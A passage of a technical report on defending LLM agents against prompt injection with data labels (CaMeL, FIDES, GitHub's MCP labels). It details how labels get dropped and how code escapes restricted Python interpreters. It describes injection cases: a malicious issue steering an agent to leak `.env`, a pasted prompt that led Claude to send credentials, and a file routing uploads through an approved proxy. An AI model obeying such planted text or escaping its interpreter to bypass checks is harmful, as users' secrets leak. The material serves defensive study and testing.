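| Function calls | The labels of all arguments, and of the object a method acts on | Finding no arguments in `source.upper()` and ignoring `source` |
| Branches | The label of the condition | Looking only at the values inside the branch |
| Loops | The label of whatever decides when the loop stops | Leaving a counter public while it counts private items |
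| Exceptions | The label of the data that caused the error | Creating the error message with a fresh label |
| Concurrent calls | The labels of that call's own inputs | Keeping one "current label" that several calls overwrite |

When Python fails to convert a string to a whole number, it raises an exception whose message quotes the string. If a plan tries to convert a password and fails, the error message contains the password.

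Branches are harder, because information can pass through them without anyone copying a value. Suppose the triage agent's plan includes these lines:

```
critical = query_quarantined_llm("Is this critical, yes or no?", issue)
if critical == "yes":
    write_file("STATUS.md", "Release blocked")
```

Both arguments to `write_file` are constants that the privileged model wrote, so an interpreter that checks only the arguments allows the call, even though the stranger who wrote the issue decides whether it runs. The usual remedy is an extra label for the current position in the program, called the program-counter label. When the interpreter enters a branch, it joins the condition's label to the program-counter label, then joins the program-counter label to everything the branch does. The `write_file` call would then count as untrusted, and the runtime would stop it unless the policy endorses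 yes-or-no answers.

Even this remedy misses an assignment that never happens:

```
note = "No production key"
if "PROD_KEY" in source:
    note = "Production key found"
```

If `.env` contains no such key, the interpreter never enters the branch and `note` stays public. Anyone who reads the comment still learns that the file has no production key. To prevent this, the interpreter has to identify in advance the variables a branch could change, and raise their labels whether or not the branch runs. The leak violates noninterference but not explicit secrecy, so whether it counts as a fault depends on which property the runtime is meant to guarantee.

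The same weakness can reveal a whole file if it occurs inside a loop. A plan could compare each character of a password with every letter of the alphabet and append the matching constant to a public string. The string would then equal the password, although the plan never copied a secret value. Nothing would lead CaMeL's privileged model to write such a loop, because it finishes the plan before the system reads the attacker's text. However, it is ordinary for a plan to contain a single branch that depends on an untrusted answer.

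### What middleware must get right

The FIDES middleware in Agent Framework handles fewer operations because it relies on the context label and doesn't interpret plan code. The difficult cases arise where labels enter and leave the middleware, especially with hidden variables.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced the feature, describes the check on `write_file` in two ways. In the first, the runtime refuses the call if the path or the body comes from an untrusted source. In the second, which appears a few lines later and in the documentation, the runtime compares the tool's settings with the context label. The two rules lead to different decisions once the runtime hides untrusted results from the main model. The context stays trusted because the model has read nothing untrusted, but the model can still pass the hidden text of a stranger's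 issue to `write_file` as the body. Middleware that checked only the context label would write that text into the repository, so it has to join the arguments' labels with the context label before it decides.

Developers can also turn off label propagation for a tool. Agent Framework lets them declare a fixed integrity for everything a tool returns, and Microsoft says this overrides the normal rule of combining the input labels. The option is meant for tools that fetch outside data. If a developer declares a text-tidying tool's output trusted and the agent gives the tool a hidden issue containing an attacker's instructions, the tidied issue comes back labeled trusted, and the main model reads those instructions in a trusted context. The propagation formula in the FIDES paper has no such exception and always includes the arguments' labels.

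### The review of pull request 5331

Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework through pull request 5331, which it merged on 5 May 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a code base, and automated reviewers, which are programs that read such changes and comment on them, reported four faults in this one:

- The code that reads labels from GitHub compared the names of confidentiality levels alphabetically.
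- Concurrent tool calls shared thread-local state.
- The code dropped a result's metadata when a call succeeded.
- Data from the client could overwrite the fields that describe a policy violation.

**Alphabetical comparison.** The label package in GitHub's MCP server, documented in pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), defines confidentiality levels as the strings "public" and "private". Most languages compare strings letter by letter, so "private" is less than "public" because *r* comes before *u*. Code that keeps the greater string as the stricter level therefore keeps "public".

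The mistake is well hidden, because alphabetical order happens to be right for every other pair of levels in Agent Framework:

| Levels combined | Correct join | Alphabetical maximum |
|---|---|---|
| public, private | private | public |
| public, user_identity | user_identity | user_identity |
| private, user_identity | user_identity | user_identity |
| trusted, untrusted | untrusted | untrusted |

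The code handles credentials and integrity labels correctly, so a developer who tested only those would miss the fault. It also preserves a result whose only level is "private", so the label on `.env` alone would survive. The fault matters when the code has to choose between levels, as it might for a search that covers a public and a private repository. GitHub's server already combines some labels itself. A GitHub developer, gokhanarkan, made its issue search return one label, the join over all the repositories it matched.

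A program that used the same comparison to enforce the cap on a sink would do more damage. It would treat the context level, "private", as within the cap, "public", and let `post_comment` publish the secret. It would also refuse harmless calls, because it would treat a public context as exceeding a private cap.

**Shared state.** A thread is one line of execution in a program, and thread-local storage gives each thread its own copy of a variable. Asynchronous Python code, however, usually runs many tool calls on a single thread and switches between them whenever one is waiting for the network. All the tools in Microsoft's triage example are asynchronous. If the shared state held the label of the call in progress, two calls could interfere like this:

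| Step | Event | Shared label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_issue` stores its label and waits for GitHub | untrusted, public |
| 2 | `read_file` starts and stores its own label | trusted, private |
| 3 | `read_issue` finishes, and the code gives the issue the shared label | trusted, private |

The stranger's issue is now labeled trusted, so `write_file` would accept a call that the issue prompted. The issue is also labeled private, which is too strict. The result depends on which call finishes first, so the same test can pass many times before it fails.

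Python's context variables keep a separate value for each asynchronous task, but they can also leak data between requests. Llama Stack, Meta's server software for AI applications, had a bug that left data in context variables after a streamed response ended. The next request then started with the previous request's data, and code that ran early, such as an authentication check, could read another customer's credentials. The fix restores each variable to its earlier value. Llama Stack does not track labels, but a label stored in such a variable could pass from one request to the next in the same way.

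Agent Framework stores labels among each item's extra properties, so code that builds a new result and copies only the text loses the label. The runtime then falls back on a default. Microsoft gave the default for an unlabelled tool as trusted and public in its May announcement, but as untrusted and public in its June documentation, where it described this as failing closed. The June default fails closed only for integrity. Under either default, a copy of `.env` that has lost its label counts as public, so the runtime fails open for confidentiality.

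**Overwritten fields.** Programs often build a message by merging two sets of named fields, and when both contain the same name the later one replaces the earlier:

```
report = {"tool": "post_comment", "reason": "context is private"}
report.update(client_data)
```

If `client_data` also has a field called `reason`, that field replaces the true one. When the developer has turned on human approval, the runtime shows the user the tool's name and the label that caused the block, and a false entry could lead the user to approve a leak. An attacker would first have to influence the client's data, and in most deployments the client is the developer's own application, so this is probably the least serious of the four.

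### How much the review proves

The reviewers were programs, and their comments do not prove that every fault was real or remained in the merged code. Such comments can still be right. In response to three findings on the issue search from Copilot, GitHub's automated reviewer, gokhanarkan (2026) added tests. In one of them, a lookup of the repository's collaborators fails, but the search still succeeds and the result has no label.

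Later evidence about Agent Framework is thin. It does not show which of the four reports were correct or when Microsoft fixed the reported faults, and it does not suggest that anyone exploited them. The June documentation ranks `user_identity` above `private` and `private` above `public`, but this describes the general function that joins labels, not the code that reads GitHub's. eavanvalkenburg (2026), in *Python*, proposed a change that keeps metadata supplied by the model out of MCP calls and sets a fixed order for merging the rest. That would prevent a similar kind of overwriting, but the proposal does not mention FIDES and was still open on 22 June. PyPI Stats' *agent framework core* lists no known vulnerabilities in the package's latest version, but that listing reflects published advisories, and developers rarely publish one for a fault they fix during review.

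The pull request also came with a coverage report, which records the statements that the tests executed. The tests ran 75% of the 705 statements in `security.py`, the file that holds the new enforcement code, and missed 173. The report on eavanvalkenburg's change in June gives 88% for the whole Python code base, and security code would ideally be above the average. But higher coverage would not have shown that the code was correct, because a test that joins "trusted" and "untrusted" executes an alphabetical comparison in full and gets the right answer.

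### Faults that GitHub found in its own gateway

GitHub has published a longer record for a different label tracker. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents on repository chores, and a gateway between the agent and the tool servers removes items whose integrity is too low. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a small reference monitor that compares sets of tags without interpreting them. Separate components called guards, each specific to one data source, attach the tags. The system also tracks confidentiality, but does not yet use it to stop leaks.

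GitHub's *Releases* lists repairs to this gateway between 22 and 27 March 2026. Most of them concern guards that misread the data they were supposed to label:

- GitHub's server can return a list of issues in two formats, and the guard recognised only one. It wrongly filtered out results in the other.
- The guard looked for the results of a repository search under the wrong name in the response. It found nothing there and silently skipped the labelling.
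- The guard read error messages as if they were pull requests, and gave them the lowest ordinary integrity.
- When information about an author was missing, the guard asked the server for it with the wrong tool names and arguments.
- The gateway did not classify three tools that change a repository as writes until after they had run.

In the next release, GitHub changed the gateway to detect when a guard has crashed and mark it as failed. Previously, a crash could go unnoticed. These fixes are stronger evidence than the comments on pull request 5331, because the developers confirmed the faults by repairing them. The release notes do not describe any attacks or specify whether the gateway released or withheld the skipped search results.

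Several of the faults made labels too strict. For example, the gateway treated workflow logs as secret even in public repositories. GitHub recorded that this stopped an agent from reading the logs it needed for a daily audit of the gateway's filtering. Users notice such faults because something stops working. Faults that make labels too permissive are harder to notice, so lists of repaired faults probably include too few of them.

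Two other repairs closed ways to bypass the checks. Until version 0.62.5 of Agentic Workflows, released on 21 March, agents that authenticated as a GitHub App were exempt from the minimum-integrity rule on public repositories. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) acknowledges that untrusted content could bypass the checks this way. The rule was most needed on public repositories, because strangers can write most freely there. In the same month, GitHub added a proxy to apply the label checks to calls from its command-line program, `gh`. Seven test suites passed, but the developers skipped the two tests that ran `gh` itself, because the program requires an encrypted connection.

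Label comparison seems to have been reliable. The faults were mostly in the code that turns GitHub's responses into labels, which has to handle every format the server uses and is much harder to keep small.

### Why attack benchmarks miss these faults

An attack benchmark such as AgentDojo reports whether an attack achieved its goal. A dropped label affects that result only if the task uses the faulty operation and the model also obeys the injection. Suppose that 1% of test runs use the faulty operation in a way that matters, and that the model obeys the attacker in 5% of those. In 600 runs the expected number of successful attacks is

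600 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.3

and the chance of seeing none at all is about 74%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a perfect score says little about rare cases. A better model makes the problem worse, since it resists more of the attacks that would have exposed the fault. Benchmarks also tend to run one task at a time, so they are unlikely to expose faults in concurrent calls.

Testing the enforcement code without the model is more effective. A script can take the model's place and attempt the forbidden call every time, which removes the 5% from the calculation. The tester can then inspect the labels directly instead of waiting for a leak.

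### Property-based and differential testing

In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that should hold for all inputs, and a program searches for an input that breaks it. This suits labels in Agent Framework well because only six are possible, so a test can try all 36 ordered pairs. An alphabetical join gets eight of them wrong.

The tester has to choose the rule carefully. A join should give the same result regardless of the order or grouping of its inputs, and joining a label with itself should return that label. The alphabetical join satisfies all of these rules because it is a valid join for alphabetical order, which is the wrong ordering. It fails only if the test checks that the result is at least as restrictive as each input, using a correct ordering that the tester wrote down separately. If the test reuses the program's own comparison, the alphabetical join will pass.

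For the rest of the enforcement code, useful properties include these:

- If the tester changes a secret input and runs the same plan again, no value labelled public may change. Random plans tested this way would expose the fault in string formatting even if the tester had never thought of it. The test also catches leaks through branches, so a tester who only wants explicit secrecy has to keep the sequence of steps fixed.
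- A stricter label on an input must never turn a refusal into an approval. The alphabetical cap check breaks this rule, because under a private cap it refuses a public context and accepts a private one.
- A tool result must get the same label when other calls run at the same time as when it runs alone, whatever order they finish in.
- If a lookup fails or a guard crashes, the result must be at least as restricted as it would have been otherwise.

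Differential testing needs no such rules. The tester gives the same input to two programs that should agree and investigates every difference. One program can be a slow, simple version of the interpreter written only for testing. Microsoft is also preparing a .NET version of FIDES, which it could test against the Python version.

The method suits parsers especially well. GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) describes a fault in Envoy AI Gateway, a program that passes MCP messages between agents and servers. The standard behind MCP makes field names case-sensitive, but the gateway did not follow it properly. An attacker could write a message that the gateway and the server parsed differently, and might get past a security check. A label tracker in the gateway's position could approve one tool call while the server carried out another. Sending random messages to both programs would probably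 reveal such a difference.

Both methods depend on a clear statement of what the code should do, and Microsoft's descriptions leave some questions open. Besides the two defaults for unlabelled tools, the treatment of `read_file` is unclear. The triage agent's list of tools exempt from the untrusted-context check contains only `read_issue`, yet in Microsoft's walkthrough the runtime allows `read_file` just after the agent has read the malicious issue. Two programmers could follow these descriptions carefully and write code that behaves differently. Differential testing would reveal the differences, but Microsoft would have to decide which behaviour is correct.

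## Can data or a plan break out of the interpreter?

An escape from the interpreter does more damage than a dropped label. When the interpreter drops a label, it still runs every step of the plan. In the string-formatting example, the secret leaks through one variable, but the runtime still checks calls to `post_comment` and `write_file`, and other values keep their labels. After an escape, code that should run inside the interpreter can do whatever the program around it can do, and there data has no labels and nothing checks the calls.

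The triage agent's runtime process holds the token for acting on GitHub. Escaped code could use the token to publish `.env` without calling `post_comment`. It could also change the context label or the policy in memory, so that the checks still run but approve everything. The reference monitor would then fail two of Anderson's requirements, that it be tamper-proof and always invoked.

### How a restricted interpreter works

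Suppose a plan contains this line:

```
title = issue.title.upper()
```

The parser turns it into a syntax tree:

```
assign to "title"
  call, with no arguments
    attribute "upper"
      attribute "title"
        variable "issue"
```

The interpreter works down the tree to the variable and then back up. It fetches `issue`, checks that the plan may read its `title`, checks that the plan may use `upper` on text, makes the call and stores the result. Each kind of node needs its own rule, and the interpreter stops when it reaches a node without one. A plan that imports a module therefore fails unless the programmer wrote a rule for imports.

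Hugging Face's smolagents, a library for agents whose models write their actions as Python code, includes an interpreter of this kind. According to the documentation page *Secure code execution*, the interpreter rejects any operation its developers have not defined and any import outside an approved list. It also limits the number of operations so that an endless loop cannot hang the program. But the documentation calls this protection "certainly not watertight".

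smolagents does not enforce labels. Neither do the other products whose escapes are described below. But its interpreter walks the syntax tree as CaMeL's does, so its faults are useful evidence of what can go wrong.

### Why Python is hard to restrict

Listing the permitted operations is easier than working out everything a plan can reach with them. Python supports reflection, so a program can inspect its own objects as it runs. An object links to its class, a class links to its parent classes, and a function links to the variables of the module that defines it. A plan could follow these links from a harmless value to a function that runs commands on the machine. Many of the links have names with two underscores on each side, so restricted interpreters usually block such names.

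A check on the syntax tree finds only the names that appear in the tree, but some of Python's built-in functions look up attributes in compiled code that the interpreter does not walk. GitLab's *GHSA-pv2j-rghr-v5r9* (2026) describes this fault in PraisonAI, another agent library. PraisonAI blocked dangerous names in the code, but a built-in text function could still look them up at run time.

Imported libraries also extend what code in the interpreter can reach. Python's `random` module, for example, contains a reference to the module that controls the operating system. Hugging Face's interpreter blocks that route, but a developer who approves a library has to consider everything reachable from it.

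A library can also be dangerous when it works as intended. *smolagents@1.26.0*, a list of known flaws in the package from the security company Snyk, warns that a plan with access to the `requests` library can contact internal services, because the interpreter doesn't filter outgoing requests. In a label-enforcing runtime, such a library would be an undeclared sink, and a plan could use it to send out a secret without escaping the interpreter. NCC Group, a security consultancy, advises developers to write narrow tools instead of extending the import list.

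Functions that the host program exposes are a third way out. `mcp-run-python` is a tool server that runs Python code for users and models. It uses Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, which runs code in its own separate memory. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) reports that the server left open Pyodide's bridge to the surrounding JavaScript program. Despite the separate memory, Python code could use the bridge to alter that program and take over the server.

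### Who could cause an escape

CaMeL's planner finishes the plan before anyone opens the malicious issue, so the attacker who wrote the issue has to find a function that mishandles data. In the triage plan, the attacker can influence the file path passed to `read_file`. If `read_file` built a shell command from that path, the attacker could hide a second command in the path.

Parsers carry a similar risk. Pickle, Python's format for saving objects, can run code while loading a file. Snyk lists a high-severity flaw of this type in smolagents, although the bug bounty programme rejected the report as out of scope. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* says the remote executors now use the safer JSON format unless a developer turns pickle on.

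Narrow formats limit what an attacker can send. In Willison's example of a CaMeL plan, the quarantined model must return an email address, and the interpreter can reject anything else. For the triage agent, the developer could require `path` to match a file that exists in the repository. This would keep shell commands out of `read_file` but still allow `.env`, so the label check would remain necessary.

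Sometimes the runtime handles hostile data before any plan exists. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such a flaw in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On startup, the program read a project's settings file before asking whether the user trusted the folder. An attacker could put a command in that file, and Claude Code would run it when a developer opened the project. Anthropic fixed the flaw by postponing reading the file until the user had agreed.

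An attacker can also reach the planner through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague to paste in a prompt that looked like routine instructions but told Claude to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. CaMeL and FIDES assume the user's message is trustworthy, so neither design rules out a malicious plan produced this way.

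The risk grows if the planner rewrites its plan after an error. Suppose `read_file(path)` fails with an error message that quotes the path. The path came from a model that had read the stranger's issue, so it may contain instructions. If the runtime gives the message to the planner and asks for a corrected plan, the attacker's words reach the model that writes the code. A safer runtime would return only a fixed error code and a line number, such as "file not found, line 3". The attacker could still cause the failure and so influence which correction the planner makes, but could not supply any text.

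FIDES avoids part of this problem because its planner sends structured tool calls instead of a program, so there is no plan language to escape from. Attackers can still look for faults in the tools and in the code that parses the calls.

### Escapes in smolagents and n8n

Public vulnerability databases list a series of flaws in the smolagents interpreter. CVE Program's *Sandbox Escape Vulnerability in huggingface/smolagents* (2025) describes one that let code use approved modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host. Five weeks later, OSV's *Sandbox escape in smolagents Local Python execution environment via dunder attributes* (2025) reported that the interpreter did not fully check special attributes. Hugging Face fixed both flaws, but NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* reports that the second fix was incomplete in three of the interpreter's functions.

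n8n, an open-source platform for automating workflows, had similar trouble. NVD's *CVE-2025-68668 Detail* describes an escape from its Pyodide-based Python feature. The developers had already added an optional replacement, which CIRCL's *GHSA-62r4-hw23-cc8v* (2025), a copy of their advisory, describes as providing more secure isolation. Twenty-three days after that advisory, JFrog's *JFSA-2026-001651077* (2026) reported an escape from the replacement.

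| Component | Published | General cause | Severity out of 10 | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents local interpreter | July 2025 | Approved modules and functions gave access to forbidden ones | 7.6 or 9.9 | 1.17.0 |
| smolagents local interpreter | September 2025 | Incomplete check on special attributes | 7.6 | 1.21.0 |
| smolagents local interpreter | March 2026 | Incomplete repair of the September flaw | 2.1 to 7.5 | No fix listed by NVD |
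| n8n Python feature using Pyodide | December 2025 | Sandbox bypass | 9.9 | 2.0.0 |
| n8n Python task runner | January 2026 | String formatting and exception handling bypassed the restrictions | 8.5 | 1.123.14, 2.3.5 and 2.4.2 |

The severity scores depend heavily on who calculates them. The CVE Program gives the July flaw 7.6, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) gives it 9.9. They differ only on whether the attack requires a user to take part and whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. For the March flaw, *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists 2.1, 6.3 and 7.5 under three versions of the same scoring system. Even a flaw with a low score would be serious for a label-enforcing runtime if it let code run outside the interpreter.

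According to OSV, the September attack on smolagents required a prompt injection to trick the agent into writing the malicious code. A planner that never reads untrusted text would be much harder to trick. In n8n, the attacker had to be a logged-in user who could edit workflows, which a stranger filing a GitHub issue could not do. These cases are good evidence that restricted Python is hard to contain, but they do not show how often an attacker could escape from CaMeL.

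Blocking one dangerous route at a time also seems to be a poor strategy. Snyk's list for smolagents version 1.26.0 includes another code-injection flaw in the interpreter, which involves converting objects to text and has no fixed version. Hugging Face's reference page for version 1.25.0 still describes the interpreter as "suitable for running untrusted code", which is hard to reconcile with the company's warning.

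### A small language for plans

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposes replacing CaMeL's Python with a small language designed for security. It would have bounded loops, simple conditions and direct function calls, but no reflection. An operation that might fail would return a value marked as a success or an error, instead of raising an exception. Labels would be part of each value's type, so a checker could reject an unsafe plan before it ran.

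The triage agent would need very little. This invented grammar is enough for the four-line plan that CaMeL might produce:

```
plan      ->  one or more steps
step      ->  name = call,  or  call
call      ->  tool(arguments)
argument  ->  name,  or  constant
```

A plan in this language cannot import a library or look up an attribute, because the grammar has no syntax for either. It also cannot join two pieces of text, so a developer who wanted the agent to put a sentence before the quoted code would have to supply a tool for that. This keeps the language small but moves some of the complexity into the tools, which the developer must also trust.

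A language model would probably also make more mistakes in a new language it had rarely seen. CaMeL uses Python because models already write it well. A restricted interpreter could keep Python's syntax and still gain most of the protection of a new language. For instance, if the interpreter has no rule for attributes, a plan cannot use them for reflection. Tallam and Miller say that CaMeL's restricted Python inherits reflection, but they do not demonstrate an escape or build the alternative, and their bibliography gives the wrong paper for CaMeL.

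The new parser, type checker and interpreter would join the trusted computing base. They could be much smaller than a Python interpreter, which would make them easier to test or prove correct.

### An interpreter in a memory-safe language

smolagents runs plans inside the standard Python interpreter, so the objects in a plan are ordinary Python objects with links to the rest of the program. Monty, a Python interpreter for AI-written code from the software company Pydantic, has its own objects instead. According to Docs.rs' *monty 0.0.21*, it contains no part of the standard interpreter and gives code no access to files or the network except through functions and folders that the developer provides. When the code calls a tool, Monty pauses, the host program runs the real function, and Monty continues with the result. The plan therefore has only the tool's name and cannot inspect the function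 behind it.

Monty is written in Rust, a language whose compiler prevents most memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list. Programmers can switch off some of these protections in blocks marked `unsafe`, and Pydantic says it uses such blocks only at critical points. The smolagents escapes used legitimate links between objects, so Rust alone would not have stopped them. Monty's separate objects defend better against that kind of attack.

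Pydantic has offered rewards to anyone who can break out of Monty. In the first round, someone escaped within 48 hours, and Pydantic patched the bug and reviewed the `unsafe` code around it. The second round opened on 30 May 2026 and offered $10,000 for reading a secret file or setting. Nobody escaped, according to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, and a third round with a reward of up to $20,000 followed in August. The second-round result is encouraging, but a failed public attack is weak evidence of security, as Anderson argued about penetration tests. Docs.rs still describes Monty as experimental, and Pydantic expects to keep finding minor logical bugs.

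A developer who built label tracking on Monty would have to trust its interpreter, its `unsafe` code and the Rust compiler. The label tracking would be additional code, which could contain its own bugs.

### A sandbox underneath the interpreter

An operating-system sandbox limits what a whole process can do, whatever code runs inside it. A container gives the process its own view of the file system and network, and a virtual machine also gives it its own operating system. Hugging Face recommends isolating generated code in this way. Isolation can limit the damage from an escape like n8n's in January. NVD's *CVE-2026-0863 Detail* says that an attacker could take over the entire installation in one configuration but would reach only a separate container in another.

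Sandboxes take time to start. Pydantic's *Monty* reports 0.8 milliseconds for a new Monty session from a pool of running processes, and 195 milliseconds for a new Docker container. The two methods can also be combined. Willison (2026), in *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, put Monty inside a second sandbox, so an attacker would need to escape from both.

The sandbox is part of the trusted base if the developer relies on it to contain an escape. That includes the operating-system kernel or the virtual machine software, the list of permitted files and network addresses, and any proxy that filters traffic. Anthropic found the standard parts dependable and its own proxy less so. Its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine that could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An attacker's file contained instructions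 for Claude to upload the user's documents to that service with the attacker's account key. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was approved, and the documents went to the attacker's account. Anthropic then changed the proxy to accept only the session's own credentials.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it adds to the trusted base | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small plan language | Reflection and imports in plans | A new parser, type checker and interpreter | Faults in tools and in label tracking |
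| Memory-safe interpreter with its own objects | Most memory errors, and links from the plan to the host's objects | The interpreter, its `unsafe` code and the compiler | Logic errors, and host functions that allow too much |
| Operating-system sandbox | Access to files, processes and addresses outside its limits | The kernel or virtual machine, the settings and any proxy | Misuse of permitted files and addresses |

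### What the outer sandbox cannot restore

The triage agent needs to contact GitHub, so the sandbox must allow it. Code that escapes from the interpreter but stays in the sandbox can still read the repository and post a comment. The sandbox allows both a comment that quotes the README and one that contains the password, because both go to a permitted address. Only the labels distinguish the two comments, and the escaped code can ignore or change them.

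A developer can preserve part of the guarantee by keeping a simpler check outside the sandbox. The interpreter runs inside the sandbox, with no network access and no GitHub token. A separate process outside holds the token, runs the tools, and tracks the join of the labels on all the data it has sent into the sandbox. Code that escapes the interpreter cannot lower that label. Once the agent has read the malicious issue and `.env`, the label is (untrusted, private), and the outer process refuses `post_comment` whatever label the interpreter reports for the text.

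This protection is imprecise. The outer process cannot detect whether an escape has happened, so it must apply the combined label on every run. It would block a harmless comment after the agent had opened a private file, even if the comment used nothing from that file. This loses the main advantage of CaMeL's separate labels for each value, so a developer might use the outer check only for the most damaging sinks. The sandbox must also start empty each time, because a secret left over from an earlier run could otherwise be sent out under a new, public label.

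## How do tool results get the wrong label?

Even when labels are enforced by an outer process that code escaping the sandbox cannot touch, someone must have labelled `.env` as private. Enforcement code can combine and compare labels, but it cannot tell from a string of text who wrote it or who may read it. People supply that information, usually when they write or configure a tool.

### Who assigns the label

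In the triage agent, the author of each tool writes the label into the tool's code. Microsoft's version of `read_issue` marks every issue as untrusted, because strangers write issues, and makes it public or private depending on the repository. Other designs give the job to someone else:

| Who assigns the label | Example | What the label can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool author | `read_issue` sets the label in its code | Which data a particular company treats as secret |
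| Deployer | SPA's fixed output label for each tool | What the tool's code really reads |
| Tool server | GitHub's MCP server labels results by repository | Who wrote a text before a collaborator saved it there |
| Gateway developer | A labelling function for another company's tool | Later changes to that tool |
| Inference rule | "Untrusted" for any tool that contacts outside sources | Anything the tool's declaration leaves out |

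The gateway in the table is an open-source program from Microsoft for servers that supply no labels. For each tool, a developer describes the result's format, writes a Python function that computes its labels from the arguments, and chooses a policy. Developers must repeat this work for every server, and so far Microsoft has done it for selected tools in its own mail and chat servers.

The knowledge needed to label a tool's results correctly is often split between people. The author of `read_file` knows that it can open any path, while the maintainers know which paths contain passwords. Microsoft's example avoids this problem by labelling everything `read_file` returns as private. But the agent has this tool so that it can quote source code in its replies, and `post_comment` accepts only a public context. The label therefore prevents the theft of `.env`, but it also prevents the agent from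 posting any comment without human approval after it has opened a source file.

A developer who wanted the agent to quote code would have to replace the blanket label with a finer rule, such as "public if the file is in the public repository, otherwise private". The agent could then quote public code, but a mistake in the rule could expose a secret.

### Results that mix several sources

Suppose the maintainers also sell a commercial version of their software. They add a tool called `get_customer`, which looks up the person who filed an issue in the company's customer database:

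```
{ "plan": "enterprise",
  "support_level": "24-hour",
  "customer_note": "text the customer typed into a web form" }
```

Staff set the first two fields, and the customer wrote the third. Microsoft's documentation gives an internal database as an example of a trusted source, so a developer might well label the whole tool as trusted. An attacker could then sign up as a customer and put instructions in the note. Even if the runtime hides issue texts from the main model, the model would read the note in a trusted context, and the runtime would let it call `write_file`.

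Labelling the whole tool as untrusted prevents this, but the runtime would then hide the entire record by default. The agent would have to open the record or ask the quarantined model to find out that the customer has paid for a 24-hour response.

Microsoft's proposed extension to MCP allows a label on each field. The server writes the address of a field next to its label, with `$` standing for the whole result. A label also applies to any nested fields that have none of their own, and it passes up to any enclosing object that has none. Here are two ways to label the customer record:

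```
Risky:   $                  trusted, private
         $.customer_note    untrusted, private

Safer:   $                  untrusted, private
         $.plan             trusted, private
         $.support_level    trusted, private
```

Both versions give the three fields the same labels. In the risky version, the record as a whole has its own label, so the untrusted label on the note does not pass up to it. A client that checks only the top-level label would treat the entire record as trusted. If the company later adds another free-text field, it inherits "trusted" in the risky version, but in the safer version it inherits "untrusted" until someone decides otherwise.

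GitHub's developers chose the opposite approach for their MCP server and put one joined label on each result, including long lists. They explain in the label package's documentation on pkg.go.dev that a result reaches the agent as a single block. Once its items are in the context, the agent can copy them anywhere together, so a "public" label on one item could encourage a developer to release text that arrived alongside private data.

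This argument works well for a runtime that puts whole results into the context, but Agent Framework can keep the pieces apart. A tool may return several items with separate labels, and the middleware hides only the untrusted ones. The main model would see the customer's plan while the note stayed in a variable. If the developer turns hiding off, both pieces enter the context and the join of their labels applies to everything after them, so the finer labels help very little.

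Microsoft's own `read_issue` does not use this option. It puts the title, the body and the author's name into one piece of text with one label, so when hiding is on, the main model cannot see who filed the issue. Returning the author as a separate item would help, although an account name is also text that its owner chose.

### Three routes to a label in Agent Framework

Microsoft describes three ways for a tool result to get its label, in order of priority:

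1. The tool attaches a label to each item it returns.
2. If an item has no label, the middleware uses the tool's `source_integrity`, a declaration that covers everything the tool returns.
3. If the tool has neither, the result takes the combined label of the tool's inputs.

Only the third route follows the propagation rule. As the text-tidying example showed, a wrong `source_integrity` can turn a stranger's instructions into trusted text. The first route appears to carry the same risk, because Microsoft says that each returned item keeps its own label. A summarising tool that always marked its summaries as trusted and public would do so even when the agent gave it untrusted or private text.

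The name `source_integrity` refers only to the integrity half of a label, and the documentation doesn't specify what happens to the confidentiality half. Suppose a developer cautiously declares a translation tool's output untrusted, and the agent uses the tool to translate a private file. If the declaration replaces only the integrity part, the translation is labeled (untrusted, private), which is safe. If it replaces the whole rule for combining input labels, the confidentiality has to come from the default, and the translation is labeled (untrusted, public) even though it contains private content.

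Microsoft advises against using `source_integrity` on tools that transform data. Following this advice avoids most of the danger under either reading, but developers have to know about it.

### What happens when nobody supplies a label

The documentation is also unclear about a tool that has no label at all. Besides the third route, it describes a default for unlabelled tool results and a separate default for unlabelled items. Suppose the author of `read_file` forgot the label, and the agent opens `.env` before it has read anything untrusted or private:

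| Rule | Label on `.env` |
|---|---|
| Combined label of the inputs | trusted, public |
| Default for an unlabelled tool result | untrusted, public |
| Default for an unlabelled item | trusted, public |
| Correct label | trusted, private |

Which rule the code applies affects the integrity label but not the confidentiality label, because all three rules label the secret as public.

Developers can change both parts of the default for unlabelled results. Setting the confidentiality part to `user_identity`, the strictest level, would make the runtime fail closed for confidentiality as well as integrity. One call to an unlabelled clock tool would then stop the agent from posting comments, but the developer would notice quickly and could label the tool.

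A result can also arrive from a server without its label. In the test by gokhanarkan described earlier, an issue search succeeds but returns no label after a lookup of collaborators fails. A client that used Microsoft's default would treat the results as public even if they came from a private repository. GitHub's current package avoids this lookup by sending the word "private" and leaving the client to find out who the readers are.

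### GitHub's rule for public and private repositories

The rule given earlier for GitHub's MCP server, which trusts files and issues only if they come from private repositories, is Microsoft's summary. The package documentation on pkg.go.dev agrees about files but not about issues, which it labels as untrusted in every repository. It also sets out several other cases:

| Result | In a public repository | In a private repository |
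|---|---|---|
| Files and commits | untrusted, public | trusted, private |
| Issues | untrusted, public | untrusted, private |
| Workflow runs and their logs | untrusted, public | untrusted, private |
| Published releases | trusted, public | trusted, private |
| Lists of releases that include a draft | trusted, private | trusted, private |
| List of collaborators | trusted, private | trusted, private |
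| Security alerts | untrusted, private | untrusted, private |

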